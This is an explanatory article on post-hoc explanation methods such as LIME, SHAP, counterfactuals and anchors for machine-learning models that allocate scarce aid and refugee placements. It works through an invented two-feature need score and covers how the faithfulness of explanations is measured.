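# Post-hoc explanations of machine-learning recommendations in high-stakes allocation decisions

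## What kind of decision is being explained, and to whom?

An allocation decision determines who receives a scarce good, or who goes to which of several places with limited room. Aid agencies make such decisions when they choose which households will get cash, and resettlement bodies make them when they choose a town for a newly arrived family. Many of these organisations now leave part of the work to a machine-learning model, a program that finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Many such models are too complicated for anyone to follow, so researchers have developed methods that run after training and produce post-hoc explanations. These are accounts of a model's output, such as why one household scored as less poor than its neighbour or why a family looked likely to find work in a particular town.

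### From a prediction to a decision

An allocation decision made with a model has three steps. First, the model predicts a number for each case, such as a household's consumption or a refugee's chance of finding work in a given town. A rule then combines these predictions with a budget or a set of quotas to produce a recommendation for each case. Finally, a person accepts or overrides the recommendation.

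*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the rural phase of Novissi, Togo's emergency cash programme during the COVID-19 pandemic. A model estimated each applicant's poverty from mobile-phone records, and the government paid the applicants it estimated to be poorest, up to a cut-off set by the budget. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) describes a Swiss system that predicts employment and recommends a canton for each refugee case within the existing quotas, while placement officers make the final decision. Where homeless people wait for housing, a model may estimate how much harm each person risks without a home. Vacant units then go to people near the top of the ranking unless a housing worker changes the match. In child-protection screening, a model estimates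 how likely a child named in a report is to come to harm, a rule flags the highest scores, and a screener decides whether to send an investigator, whose time is the scarce resource.

Human judgement can play almost no part in individual decisions. Togo's government designed Novissi to run without face-to-face contact from registration to payment, so people used their judgement mainly to choose the model and the cut-off.

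Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, write down the middle step for a programme that wants to reach the worst-off, such as job seekers at risk of long-term unemployment. Let $x$ stand for what the agency knows about a person, $f(x)$ for the probability that the person is among the worst-off, and $\alpha$ for the share of people the programme can serve. The best rule is then

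$$\pi(x) = 1 \text{ if } f(x) \geq t_\alpha, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where 1 means that the person gets the good and $t_\alpha$ is the cut-off that lets through the share $\alpha$. The cut-off depends on the budget and on everybody else's scores. Someone with the same score can get the good one year and miss it the next.

*Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2026) shows how much the allocation rule matters, using simulations built from household surveys in nine African countries. The benchmark was what a policymaker who knew every household's consumption could achieve with the same budget. The usual rule, which treats each prediction as exact, got 14.6% of the way to that benchmark with predictions from a simple linear formula and 20.7% with a more flexible machine-learning predictor. A rule that allowed for the error in each prediction got 24.5% of the way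 with the simple formula, and reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as the usual rule did with the same predictions. An explanation of those predictions would have been the same under both rules, although different households got the money.

Refugee placement uses a more complicated rule. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm for Annie Moore, the software an American resettlement agency uses to place weekly batches of refugees among local offices with yearly capacities. Because it holds places back for people who may arrive later in the year, the town it suggests for one family depends partly on families that have not arrived yet. The algorithm achieves over 98% of the employment possible with perfect hindsight, compared with under 90% for methods closer to the existing practice of optimizing each batch separately.

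### Scarcity and error

Official development assistance from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, to $174.3 billion, the largest yearly fall on record, according to *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) from the OECD, which keeps the aid statistics. Humanitarian assistance fell faster, by 35.8% to $15.5 billion. These figures are preliminary, but the decline is hardly in doubt. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (June 2026) forecasts a further fall of 6.9% in 2026, which would take aid to its lowest level since 2014. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a paper on a model for ranking aid recipients, cites the United Nations' 2026 count of 239 million people in need, of whom the UN appeal aims to reach 135 million.

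When a programme can pay only some of the people who need it, each mistaken payment uses money that could have gone to a poorer person. Economists measure two kinds of mistake. The exclusion error is the share of the target group that the programme misses, and the inclusion error is the share of recipients who are outside the target group. Both are large even for established methods. The most common method is the proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from visible traits such as housing and family size. Yamin cites 2018 research in which basic versions of the test had an average exclusion error of about 72% and an inclusion error of about 37% across nine African countries. Nowak cites a review of 42 poverty-targeted schemes in 25 countries in which every scheme had an exclusion error of at least 44%. These rates show what level of error is normal, but they are a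 poor way to rank programmes because they depend heavily on where each programme draws the poverty line and how many people it can pay.

Novissi is the best-documented case of machine learning in this role. When the pandemic arrived, Togo had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, did not record income. The government first paid informal workers around the capital. It then ran a rural phase with the charity GiveDirectly, which aimed to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons. There was money for 29% of those who registered. Aiken and colleagues surveyed 8,915 mobile subscribers by phone in September 2020, estimated each one's poverty with a proxy means test, and simulated whom each targeting method would have selected. The phone-based model missed 53% of the poorest 29%, while the other methods available to the government at the time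 missed between 59% and 78%. Because the simulation paid as many people as it counted as poorest, 53% of the people the model selected were also outside that group.

Nowak describes the 53% as the share of eligible households that the system excluded "as deployed", which is too loose. The figure describes the deployed method, but it comes from a simulation on individual phone users that treated one estimate of poverty as the truth when judging another. Among surveyed people who had a voter card and managed to register, the model missed fewer of the poorest, 39%. But the 53% leaves out everyone the model never scored. In rural Togo, only half of individuals and a third of women owned a phone in 2018–19. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those who tried eventually succeeded. These losses overlap, so multiplying them together would overstate the total, but explaining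 the model's output cannot help the people it never scored.

By the survey's proxy means test, 76% of the people surveyed lived on less than $1.90 a day, the international poverty line at the time. There was money for only 29%, so even with perfect targeting, about two-thirds of those turned down would be below that line. For most of them, "the model found that you are not poor" would therefore be the wrong explanation.

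### How the model learns, and why nobody can read it

The Novissi model used gradient boosting, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees because one small tree predicts badly on its own. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a subscriber made more than ten calls at night last month or whether most of the calls went through towers in the north. Each chain of answers leads to a number.

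Training starts from the crudest possible guess, the average over all past cases. The program computes how far this guess is off for each case and fits a small tree that predicts those errors from the features, the items of information that the model uses. It adds a fraction of the tree's answer to the guess, works out the errors that remain, and fits the next tree to them. For the usual squared measure of error, each round follows

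$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \nu\, h_m(x),$$

where $F_{m-1}$ is the prediction so far, $h_m$ is the new tree and $\nu$ is the fraction, often about 0.1. Take an invented household that lives on $1.10 a day in a sample whose average is $1.60. The first guess is 50 cents too high. Suppose the first tree groups the household with others for which the guess was 30 cents too high on average. The prediction then drops by a tenth of that, to $1.57, and the second tree starts from the remaining 47 cents.

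Aiken and colleagues gave their models between 857 and 1,042 features of phone use and tried versions with up to 100 trees of up to 20 end points each. A model of the largest size contains 1,900 yes-or-no questions and computes a subscriber's score by adding one number from each of its 100 trees to a starting average. Anyone with the model file could print the trees, but the same feature may appear in dozens of them, with different thresholds and after different earlier questions, so its effect on one person's score depends on that person's other features. The problem is greater in refugee placement, where the 2018 matching study that *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) uses as a case also chose gradient-boosted trees and fitted a separate model for every location.

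A model also learns to predict only the target its makers give it. Novissi's designers could not measure consumption by phone, so they trained the model to reproduce the proxy means test, which captured about 48% of the variation in consumption in an earlier national survey. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the test. Even a perfect explanation of someone's Novissi score would therefore show only how the model reached a rough estimate of a proxy for poverty.

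### Local, global and built-in explanations

A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over all cases. Aiken and colleagues published one for Novissi, based on how often the model's decision trees split on each feature. The locations of a subscriber's calls ranked very high, as did night-time calling and the use of mobile data and mobile money. Location was so informative that a model using nothing else reached a correlation of 0.35 with the proxy means test, compared with 0.41 for the full model.

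Knowing how the model works overall is useful, but it does not tell an applicant why she missed the cut-off. She may have lost her place because of a few large mobile-money transfers, even though most subscribers in her district score as poor. A local explanation deals only with her case. It usually either gives a number for each feature's contribution to her score or states what would have had to be different for the result to change.

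Interpretable models need no separate explanation because they are simple enough for their own workings to serve as one. The proxy means test for Togo, for example, is a weighted sum of 12 household traits, and anyone can look up the weight of each. Aiken and colleagues tried another interpretable model on the phone data, a rule that paid whoever spent least on calls and texts. It missed 68% of the poorest, while the full model missed 53%. Simpler models do not always perform so much worse. In a simulation of a nationwide programme, the proxy means test missed 37% of the poorest and the phone model 50%, although the test had the advantage of fresh calibration on the same survey. Togo used the opaque phone model because it had phone records for millions of people and no list of their household traits.

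An interpretable model's calculation is its own explanation. A post-hoc explanation is a separate calculation that describes the model's, and that description can be wrong. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what the model does with the case, regardless of whether the model was right about the person.

### The caseworker, the applicant and the auditor

A caseworker needs an explanation to decide whether to override a recommendation. In the Swiss system, officers keep the final say so that they can use information that the administrative data lacks. To do that well, they need to know which facts the model has already used. Suppose a refugee speaks good French and the system recommends a German-speaking canton. If the model had his French on record and still predicted better chances there, an officer who moves him because of his French counts the same fact twice. If the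 record left the language blank, the override adds information the model lacked. The officer therefore needs a local explanation, in terms of the facts in the file, that is accurate for this refugee and not just for refugees on average.

A person affected by the decision needs grounds to contest it, such as an error in the data, a feature that shouldn't count, or a change they could make to get a different result, which researchers call recourse. Families in Togo often share a phone or keep several SIM cards. An applicant who learns that heavy use of mobile money raised her score can answer that her brother runs his business through her number. She also needs to know the cut-off, since a list of features won't show that the money ran out just before her turn. Most applicants will see only one explanation, so they won't learn the quirks that a caseworker may notice after seeing hundreds.

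An auditor, who may be a regulator, a researcher or the agency's own reviewer, wants to check the system as a whole. Some of this work needs no explanation of the model. To find out whether Novissi's method treated groups unequally, Aiken and colleagues compared the model's ranking with a ranking by measured consumption in the earlier national survey. They found that women were not systematically more likely than men to be wrongly excluded, and that accuracy differed slightly between groups. Explanations are useful when the auditor wants to know what produced a pattern. For example, they can reveal that a model relies on a field that staff fill in only after the decision, and which will be empty for every new applicant. A global explanation suits this task, though an auditor may also read the local explanations for a sample of refusals. Both approaches require faithful explanations, because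 one that omits a feature the model used can hide the fault the auditor is looking for.

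## How do post-hoc methods explain a single case?

Most post-hoc methods alter some features of the case being explained, run the altered versions through the model and record how the output changes. Some use these results to give each feature a weight. Others look for a small change that reverses the outcome, or for a rule that almost guarantees the original outcome. Explanation by past cases instead compares the unaltered case with real ones.

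An invented model with two features keeps the arithmetic short. It gives each household a need score,

$$\text{score} = 0.2 + 0.1D + 0.1R + 0.4DR,$$

where $D = 1$ means many dependants and $R = 1$ means a poor roof. Aid goes to households that score above 0.4.

| Dependants | Roof | Need score | Aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| few | sound | 0.2 | no |
| many | sound | 0.3 | no |
| few | poor | 0.3 | no |
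| many | poor | 0.8 | yes |

Either hardship alone adds 0.1 to the score, but the two together add 0.6, because the last term is added only when both are present. The household whose result we want to explain has both, so its score is 0.8 and it gets aid. A post-hoc method has to recover this pattern from the scores, as it would with a model made of a hundred trees.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME is based on the idea that a complicated model may behave almost like a simple weighted sum for cases close to the one being explained. It finds that weighted sum in four steps.

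1. It makes many altered copies of the household, changing a random selection of features each time.
2. It runs every copy through the model and stores the score.
3. It gives each copy $z$ a weight that falls with its distance $d$ from the real household $x$, namely $\pi(z) = \exp(-d(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. The width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls.
4. It picks a handful of features and fits the weighted sum $g$ that makes $\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(z) - g(z))^2$ as small as possible, where $f(z)$ is the model's score for the copy.

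The caseworker sees the weights in $g$ as a short list or bar chart, such as "poor roof +0.37, many dependants +0.37".

The size of those numbers depends heavily on $\sigma$. Suppose LIME uses each of the four possible versions of the household once. If all four count equally, the best fit is $0.1 + 0.3D + 0.3R$. This gives the real household 0.7, while the model gives it 0.8, because no weighted sum of the two features can reproduce all four scores. If each altered feature halves a copy's weight, the coefficients for the roof and the dependants are both 0.37. If each alteration cuts the weight to a tenth, they are both 0.46. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the coefficients approach 0.5, which is how much the model's score would fall if only one of the two features changed.

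Each of these answers is right for a neighbourhood of a certain size, and the caseworker sees only one. The size is usually the software's default, three-quarters of the square root of the number of features. That default has no particular connection to which households an aid agency would consider similar.

The number of copies also affects the explanation. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) applied LIME to one person in COMPAS, a dataset on American criminal defendants, first with 100 copies and then with 2,000, and the two sets of weights contradicted each other. The paper's own variant, BayesLIME, puts a range around each weight. With 100 copies, the ranges overlapped so much that no feature clearly ranked first, but with 2,000, being female clearly did. By the paper's formula, the ranges narrow with the square root of the number of copies, so halving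 their width takes four times as many copies.

LIME's documentation lists further settings, including the distance measure and the maximum number of features to show. By default, the software also divides continuous features into quartiles, so an explanation may refer to "income in the lowest quartile" and give the same weight to everyone in that band.

LIME's software has changed little in recent years. DepScope, a package index, lists 0.2.0.1 as the latest Python version, with about 113,000 downloads a week. As of May 2025, the code had last changed in July 2024, according to another index, Ecosyste.ms. DepScope lists a more recent release for the statistical language R, version 0.5.4, from December 2025.

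### Shapley values and SHAP

A more obvious way to measure a feature's effect is to change only that feature. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and colleagues, 2021) builds on this idea to explain a gradient-boosted model that estimates household income. The program replaces one feature of a household, such as schooling, with each value found in the data in turn. It then averages the resulting changes in estimated income, giving common values more weight, so the social worker sees each feature's effect as an amount of money.

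Changing features one at a time miscounts their effects when the features interact. In the invented example, suppose the reference case is a household with few dependants and a sound roof, which scores 0.2. Giving the original household the reference household's roof lowers its score from 0.8 to 0.3, so the roof gets 0.5. Giving it the reference household's number of dependants instead also lowers the score to 0.3, so the dependants get 0.5 too. The two effects add up to 1.0, although the original household scores only 0.6 above the reference, because the method counts the joint term of 0.4 twice.

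Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture, count it once. The calculation starts from the reference case and gives it the household's features one by one, noting how much each adds when it arrives. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. Let $F$ be the set of all features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in $S$ have the household's values and the rest have the reference values. Feature $i$ then gets

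$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ arrive before $i$. With two features there are only two orders. If the dependants arrive first, they raise the score from 0.2 to 0.3. If they arrive after the poor roof, they raise it from 0.3 to 0.8. Their Shapley value is therefore

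$$\phi_D = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 - 0.2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - 0.3) = 0.3,$$

and the roof gets 0.3 by the same calculation. The values always add up to the gap between the case and the reference:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i, \qquad 0.8 = 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the output for the reference.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied these values to machine-learning models under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They call the additivity property local accuracy. They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one number per feature, only Shapley values combine local accuracy with two other properties. The first is that a feature absent from the case gets zero. The second is that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, the feature's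 value does not fall. LIME with its usual weights does not guarantee all three properties. For example, it lacked local accuracy when it gave 0.7 for a household that scored 0.8.

The proof applies only once somebody has chosen what to put in place of an absent feature, and that choice can change the explanation completely. If the same household is compared with one that has many dependants and a sound roof, the roof gets 0.5 and the dependants get nothing. If it is compared with the average of a register in which half the households have many dependants and, independently, half have poor roofs, the starting value is 0.4 and each feature gets 0.2. All three explanations add up exactly, so the agency cannot choose between them on arithmetic alone and has to decide which comparison its staff need.

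Correlated features raise a further difficulty. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's average output over cases that share the features in $S$. Because this average is hard to compute, they also offer an approximation that fills in the other features as if they were independent of those in $S$. Suppose the register also records whether a house has a ceiling, the model ignores this, and houses with poor roofs rarely have one. Under the original definition, "no ceiling" gets some of the credit for a high score because households without ceilings tend to score higher. The approximation gives it no credit, but requires scoring households unlike any in the register.

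Carrillo and colleagues first altered one feature at a time, which produced ten-year-olds with graduate degrees. The training data contained no such children, so the model's estimates for them were close to meaningless. They changed the program to replace any features that no longer fit when it alters a person's age. They then had it alter two features at once, giving little weight to rare pairs of values, and draw the new values only from households below the poverty line. The resulting numbers show how a household differs from a poor one, though unlike Shapley values they need not add up to the difference in the model's estimates. Social workers at national institutions in Costa Rica used the finished platform. It compares a household with the median poor household on housing and services, assets, occupation and demographic traits, and it lists missing answers and the date of the data.

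Computing Shapley values exactly is slow if a program has to try every set of features. For the smallest of the Novissi models, with 857 features, the number of possible sets has 258 digits. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's solutions, runs a sample of combinations through the model and fits a weighted sum to the results. Slack and colleagues point out that LIME fits its weighted sum in the same way and differs mainly in how much weight it gives each combination. Kernel SHAP takes these weights from the Shapley formula. They are infinite for the household itself and for the reference, so the fit must pass through both 0.8 and 0.2. The user still has to choose how many combinations to sample.

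Models made of decision trees, such as Novissi's, do not need this sampling, because a faster method in the SHAP software, Tree SHAP, computes exact values from the trees themselves. Version 0.52.0, which SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date to 28 May 2026, can treat absent features in two ways. According to SHAP's documentation, if the user supplies background cases, ideally between 100 and 1,000, the program fills in absent features from those cases. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) notes that this default ignores how features are related in the data. If the user supplies no background cases, the program uses the number of training cases that went down each branch of the trees. Two offices using the same model can therefore get different explanations for the same applicant if only one supplies background cases.

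The units are also easy to misread. For yes-or-no models from the XGBoost library, SHAP's default contributions add up to the log-odds, a rescaled version of the probability. A contribution of +1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 90% only to 96%. A caseworker who reads the contributions as percentage points will get their sizes wrong. The software has a setting that explains the probability itself.

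For the household, SHAP's list would be "many dependants +0.3, poor roof +0.3", which doesn't show that each hardship adds little without the other. SHAP can also produce a table of interactions for tree models, and the newer package shapiq is designed specifically for interactions. Such a breakdown, measured against the reference with neither hardship, gives 0.1 to the dependants, 0.1 to the roof and 0.4 to the pair. This recovers the invented formula exactly, but with 857 features there are more than 366,000 pairs to report.

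### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have led to a different result, without dividing the score among the inputs. For the household, it reads: "With a sound roof, your score would have been 0.3 and you would not have received aid." The program needs the cut-off as well as the model to determine when the result changes. The statement is true of the model because the program ran the model on the altered household and got that score. However, it covers only that one altered version of the household.

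*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) sets out the standard way of finding the change. For a case $x$ and a target score $y'$, the program looks for the altered case $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term penalises altered cases that miss the target, and the second penalises distance from the real case. The program solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. It repeats this from several random starting points and keeps the best result, since a single search can get stuck on a change that is larger than necessary.

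The answer depends on what counts as a small change. Adding up raw differences makes no sense when one feature is measured in dollars and another in rooms, so the 2017 paper recommends

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature $k$ from its median. A change then counts as large if it is large by the standards of the data. The formula also tends to leave most features alone, which keeps the explanation short.

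The paper compares ordinary squared distance with the recommended distance, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With squared distance, the nearest case with an average prediction had an exam score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, which no student can have. With the recommended distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

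In the same experiment, the counterfactuals for both black students among the five examples changed their race to white as well as raising their exam scores, so the predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that a model ignores race, because the white students' counterfactuals left race unchanged even though the same network produced their predictions.

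The household has a second counterfactual that is just as close. With few dependants and a poor roof it would also score 0.3 and lose the aid. A program that reports one change has to pick between them, and nothing in the explanation would show that it had. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, addressed this with a method called DiCE, which searches for several counterfactuals at once and rewards sets whose members differ from each other. For two counterfactuals at distance $\delta$ from each other the reward is

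$$1 - \frac{1}{(1+\delta)^2},$$

which is zero if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. DiCE measures distance between categories by the share of them that differ. The two altered households differ in both features, so $\delta = 1$ and the reward is 0.75.

Users of DiCE choose how many counterfactuals to request and how to balance their variety against their closeness to the real case. They can also limit a feature's range or freeze it, for example to rule out counterfactuals in which a widow is 30 years younger. Without such limits, DiCE changes each feature as if it were independent of the others, and may propose a higher degree together with a lower age.

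Both of these search methods need a model whose output changes smoothly, so that the program can calculate which small changes bring the output nearer the target. A decision tree's output instead stays flat and then jumps. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) list more than 50 methods in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, including several for trees and others that need only the model's outputs. Some of these use genetic algorithms, which make random changes to a set of altered cases, keep the most promising ones and repeat.

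The survey also distinguishes the profile that would have led to a different result from the actions that would produce that profile. The distinction matters because acting on one feature can change others. For example, when a father takes a job in another town, his family's income goes up but the number of adults living at home goes down. Advice about which actions to take therefore requires causal knowledge that the model does not contain. When aid is based on need, a correct explanation can also describe a change that nobody should make. A refused household with many dependants and a sound roof could correctly learn that it would have received aid if its roof had been poor.

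DiCE is still in common use. *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular frameworks and uses a language model to explain DiCE's tables of altered profiles in words. *DiCE-Extended* (2025) proposes a more robust variant. The review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (August 2026) covers both DiCE and a newer tool, CFNOW, which first finds any altered case that flips the result and then moves it closer to the original.

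### Anchors

The weights LIME gives for one case do not show which other cases they apply to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) give an example in *Anchors* of a model that judges whether film reviews are favourable. In a review containing "not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight, and a reader who applied this to "not good" would expect the wrong result. They therefore proposed anchors, which are if-then rules with a stated scope. An anchor is a set of conditions that the case meets and that almost always lead to the same result, whatever the other features are.

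To test a rule, the program holds the features in the rule fixed, fills in the others from real cases, and runs these altered cases through the model. The rule's precision is the share of altered cases that keep the original result, and the paper requires at least 95%. The rule's coverage is the share of all cases that meet its conditions. The search starts from an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition with the highest estimated precision. It uses most of its model runs on the conditions that are hardest to tell apart, and stops once there is enough evidence that the rule has reached the required precision.

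Take again a register in which half the households have many dependants and, independently, half have poor roofs. For a household that gets aid, "many dependants" alone has a precision of 50%, because households with many dependants get aid only if their roofs are also poor. The anchor has to be "many dependants and a poor roof", which has a precision of 100% and covers a quarter of the register. For a refused household with neither hardship, "sound roof" is enough, because no household with a sound roof scores above 0.3, and this rule covers half the register. A caseworker who sees both rules can work out that aid requires both hardships, which the equal SHAP values of 0.3 do not show.

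On real data the rules can be blunt. Ribeiro and colleagues explained models of 400 gradient-boosted trees, and for one loan application the anchor was a credit score of 649 or less. For a released prisoner whom another model predicted would be rearrested, the anchor included being male and black, along with his previous convictions, marital status and type of crime. Cases near a cut-off, which are often the ones disputed in allocation decisions, tend to need longer rules that cover fewer people.

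The user chooses the required precision and the data from which the program fills in the other features, and has to divide continuous features such as income into bands. The Alan Turing Institute warns in its guide to the technique that these bands can create arbitrary thresholds, that the search needs a lot of sampling, and that it may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too high. The explanation library Alibi includes a version that builds on the original code.

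### Similar past cases

Caseworkers often justify a decision by pointing to a similar case, and a program can explain a recommendation in the same way. It uses a distance measure to compare the household with stored past cases, and returns the nearest ones with their scores or results. A housing officer might see the five most similar applicants and learn that four of them received a flat.

Past cases with the same result suggest that the household belongs to a group that the system treats alike. The nearest past case with the opposite result serves as a counterfactual, and Karimi and colleagues include a method that finds it by searching the whole dataset. Because the family is real, it cannot have an impossible combination of features, such as a ten-year-old with a degree. But it may differ from the household in a dozen ways, so the reader cannot tell which of them mattered. A variant that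 Mothilal and colleagues mention, MMD-critic, selects prototypes, which are typical cases, and "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. Criticisms can show a caseworker that an applicant is unusual.

Besides the number of cases to show, the main choice is again the distance measure. Carrillo and colleagues found this measure awkward to define for household data, which mix amounts, categories and yes-or-no answers. With many features, almost every household is far from every other, so even the nearest may not be similar.

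A distance measure can also ignore how the model works. In the invented register, a household with many dependants and a sound roof differs from the aided household in only one feature, yet the model scores it 0.3 instead of 0.8. If the two households also shared eight other features, a distance measure would rate them as nearly identical. For tree models, a developer can instead count how many trees send both households to the same end point. This measure rates households as similar if the model treats them similarly, though a caseworker may no longer see the resemblance.

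## What makes an explanation faithful, and how is that measured?

For the invented household with many dependants and a poor roof, SHAP gives the roof 0.3, and changing one feature at a time gives it 0.5. Both calculations are correct, so an agency can't decide which number to show its staff by checking the arithmetic. It needs a standard for what an explanation should get right, and a way to test whether an explanation meets that standard.

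### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation describes the model, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. Researchers often confuse the two. Suppose an agency trains a program to write a sentence explaining each score, using past caseworkers' explanations as examples. The sentences will sound like a good caseworker's, but nothing in the training ties them to the model's calculation. If a household scored high because of its district, the sentence may instead mention the condition of its roof. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone relies on it for a serious decision, such as when a judge considers a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

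Nobody can judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, a person who could would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing explanations with the reasons an expert would give therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make fewer mistakes, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because a persuasive explanation convinces people whether or not the model is correct.

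Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model would not show how the phenomenon the model predicts works. For example, a faithful explanation of a Novissi score might show that night-time calls affected the score, but it would not show that night-time calls cause poverty.

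Jacovi and Goldberg expect every post-hoc method to fail somewhere, because an explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and for which models and cases, instead of collecting counterexamples.

### Predicting what the model will do

Most tests of faithfulness alter the case, run the model again and compare the new score with what the explanation implies. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, apply this idea to feature attributions with a measure called infidelity:

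$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_i \phi_i I_i - \bigl(f(x) - f(x-I)\bigr)\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, $I$ is the change the tester makes to the case, and $f$ is the model's score. The sum is the drop in score the attributions predict, and the inner bracket is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better. For the household, $I_i = 1$ if the tester removes hardship $i$, and $I_i = 0$ if not.

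| Change to the household | Actual drop | Drop predicted by SHAP (0.3 each) | Drop predicted by one-at-a-time effects (0.5 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound roof | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| few dependants | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

If the tester removes only one hardship at a time, SHAP has an infidelity of 0.04 and the one-at-a-time effects have zero. If the tester always removes both, SHAP has zero and the one-at-a-time effects have 0.16. Yeh and colleagues proved that, in general, attributions found by removing single features have the lowest possible infidelity when the test removes single features, and Shapley values have the lowest when the test draws combinations with the Shapley weights. A method can therefore get a perfect score simply because the test makes the same changes the method does.

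Yeh and colleagues also measure how much an explanation changes when the case changes slightly. An explanation that named household size for every applicant would be perfectly stable, so a stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful.

Many explanations only name a few features and give no numbers. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that process text, proposed two measures for these. Let $R$ be the set of named features, $x^{R}$ the case with only those features kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the case with them removed. Then

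$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x^{\setminus R}).$$

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency, meaning that the named features alone keep the score up, and high comprehensiveness, meaning that the score falls without them.

One explanation of the household's score names only the poor roof. If the roof stays poor but the dependants are reset to few, the score falls from 0.8 to 0.3, so sufficiency is a poor 0.5. If the roof is repaired but the dependants stay the same, the score also falls to 0.3, so comprehensiveness is a good 0.5. A second invented model gives 0.8 to any household with at least one of the two hardships and 0.2 to the rest. For this model, the same explanation has a perfect sufficiency of 0, because the poor roof alone keeps the score at 0.8. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst result here, because the dependants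 keep the score at 0.8 when the roof is repaired.

DeYoung and colleagues could delete words from a text, but every household has some kind of roof, so the tester has to replace that value with another. The choice of reference case therefore affects these tests as well as Shapley values.

In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) applied both measures to SHAP explanations of a model that predicts which human-rights violations a court case involves. They then retrained the model with an extra term meant to reduce stereotyping. The retrained model classified cases as well as before, but sufficiency got worse in all five training runs. An agency that retrains its model should therefore test the explanations again, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

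### Comparing explanations across cases

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, look at whether a system's explanations fit together. If two applicants receive the same explanation and only one of them receives aid, the explanation has left something out. They define the consistency of an explanation as the chance that another case with the same explanation has the same result:

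$$m^c(x) = \Pr\bigl(y(x') = y(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\bigr),$$

where $y(x)$ is the result, such as aid or no aid, and $e(x)$ is the explanation. Their second measure covers every case that the explanation fits, even if the system explained that case differently:

$$m^s(x) = \Pr\bigl(y(x') = y(x) \mid e(x) \text{ is true of } x'\bigr).$$

They call this sufficiency too, although it is a different quantity from the one DeYoung and colleagues use.

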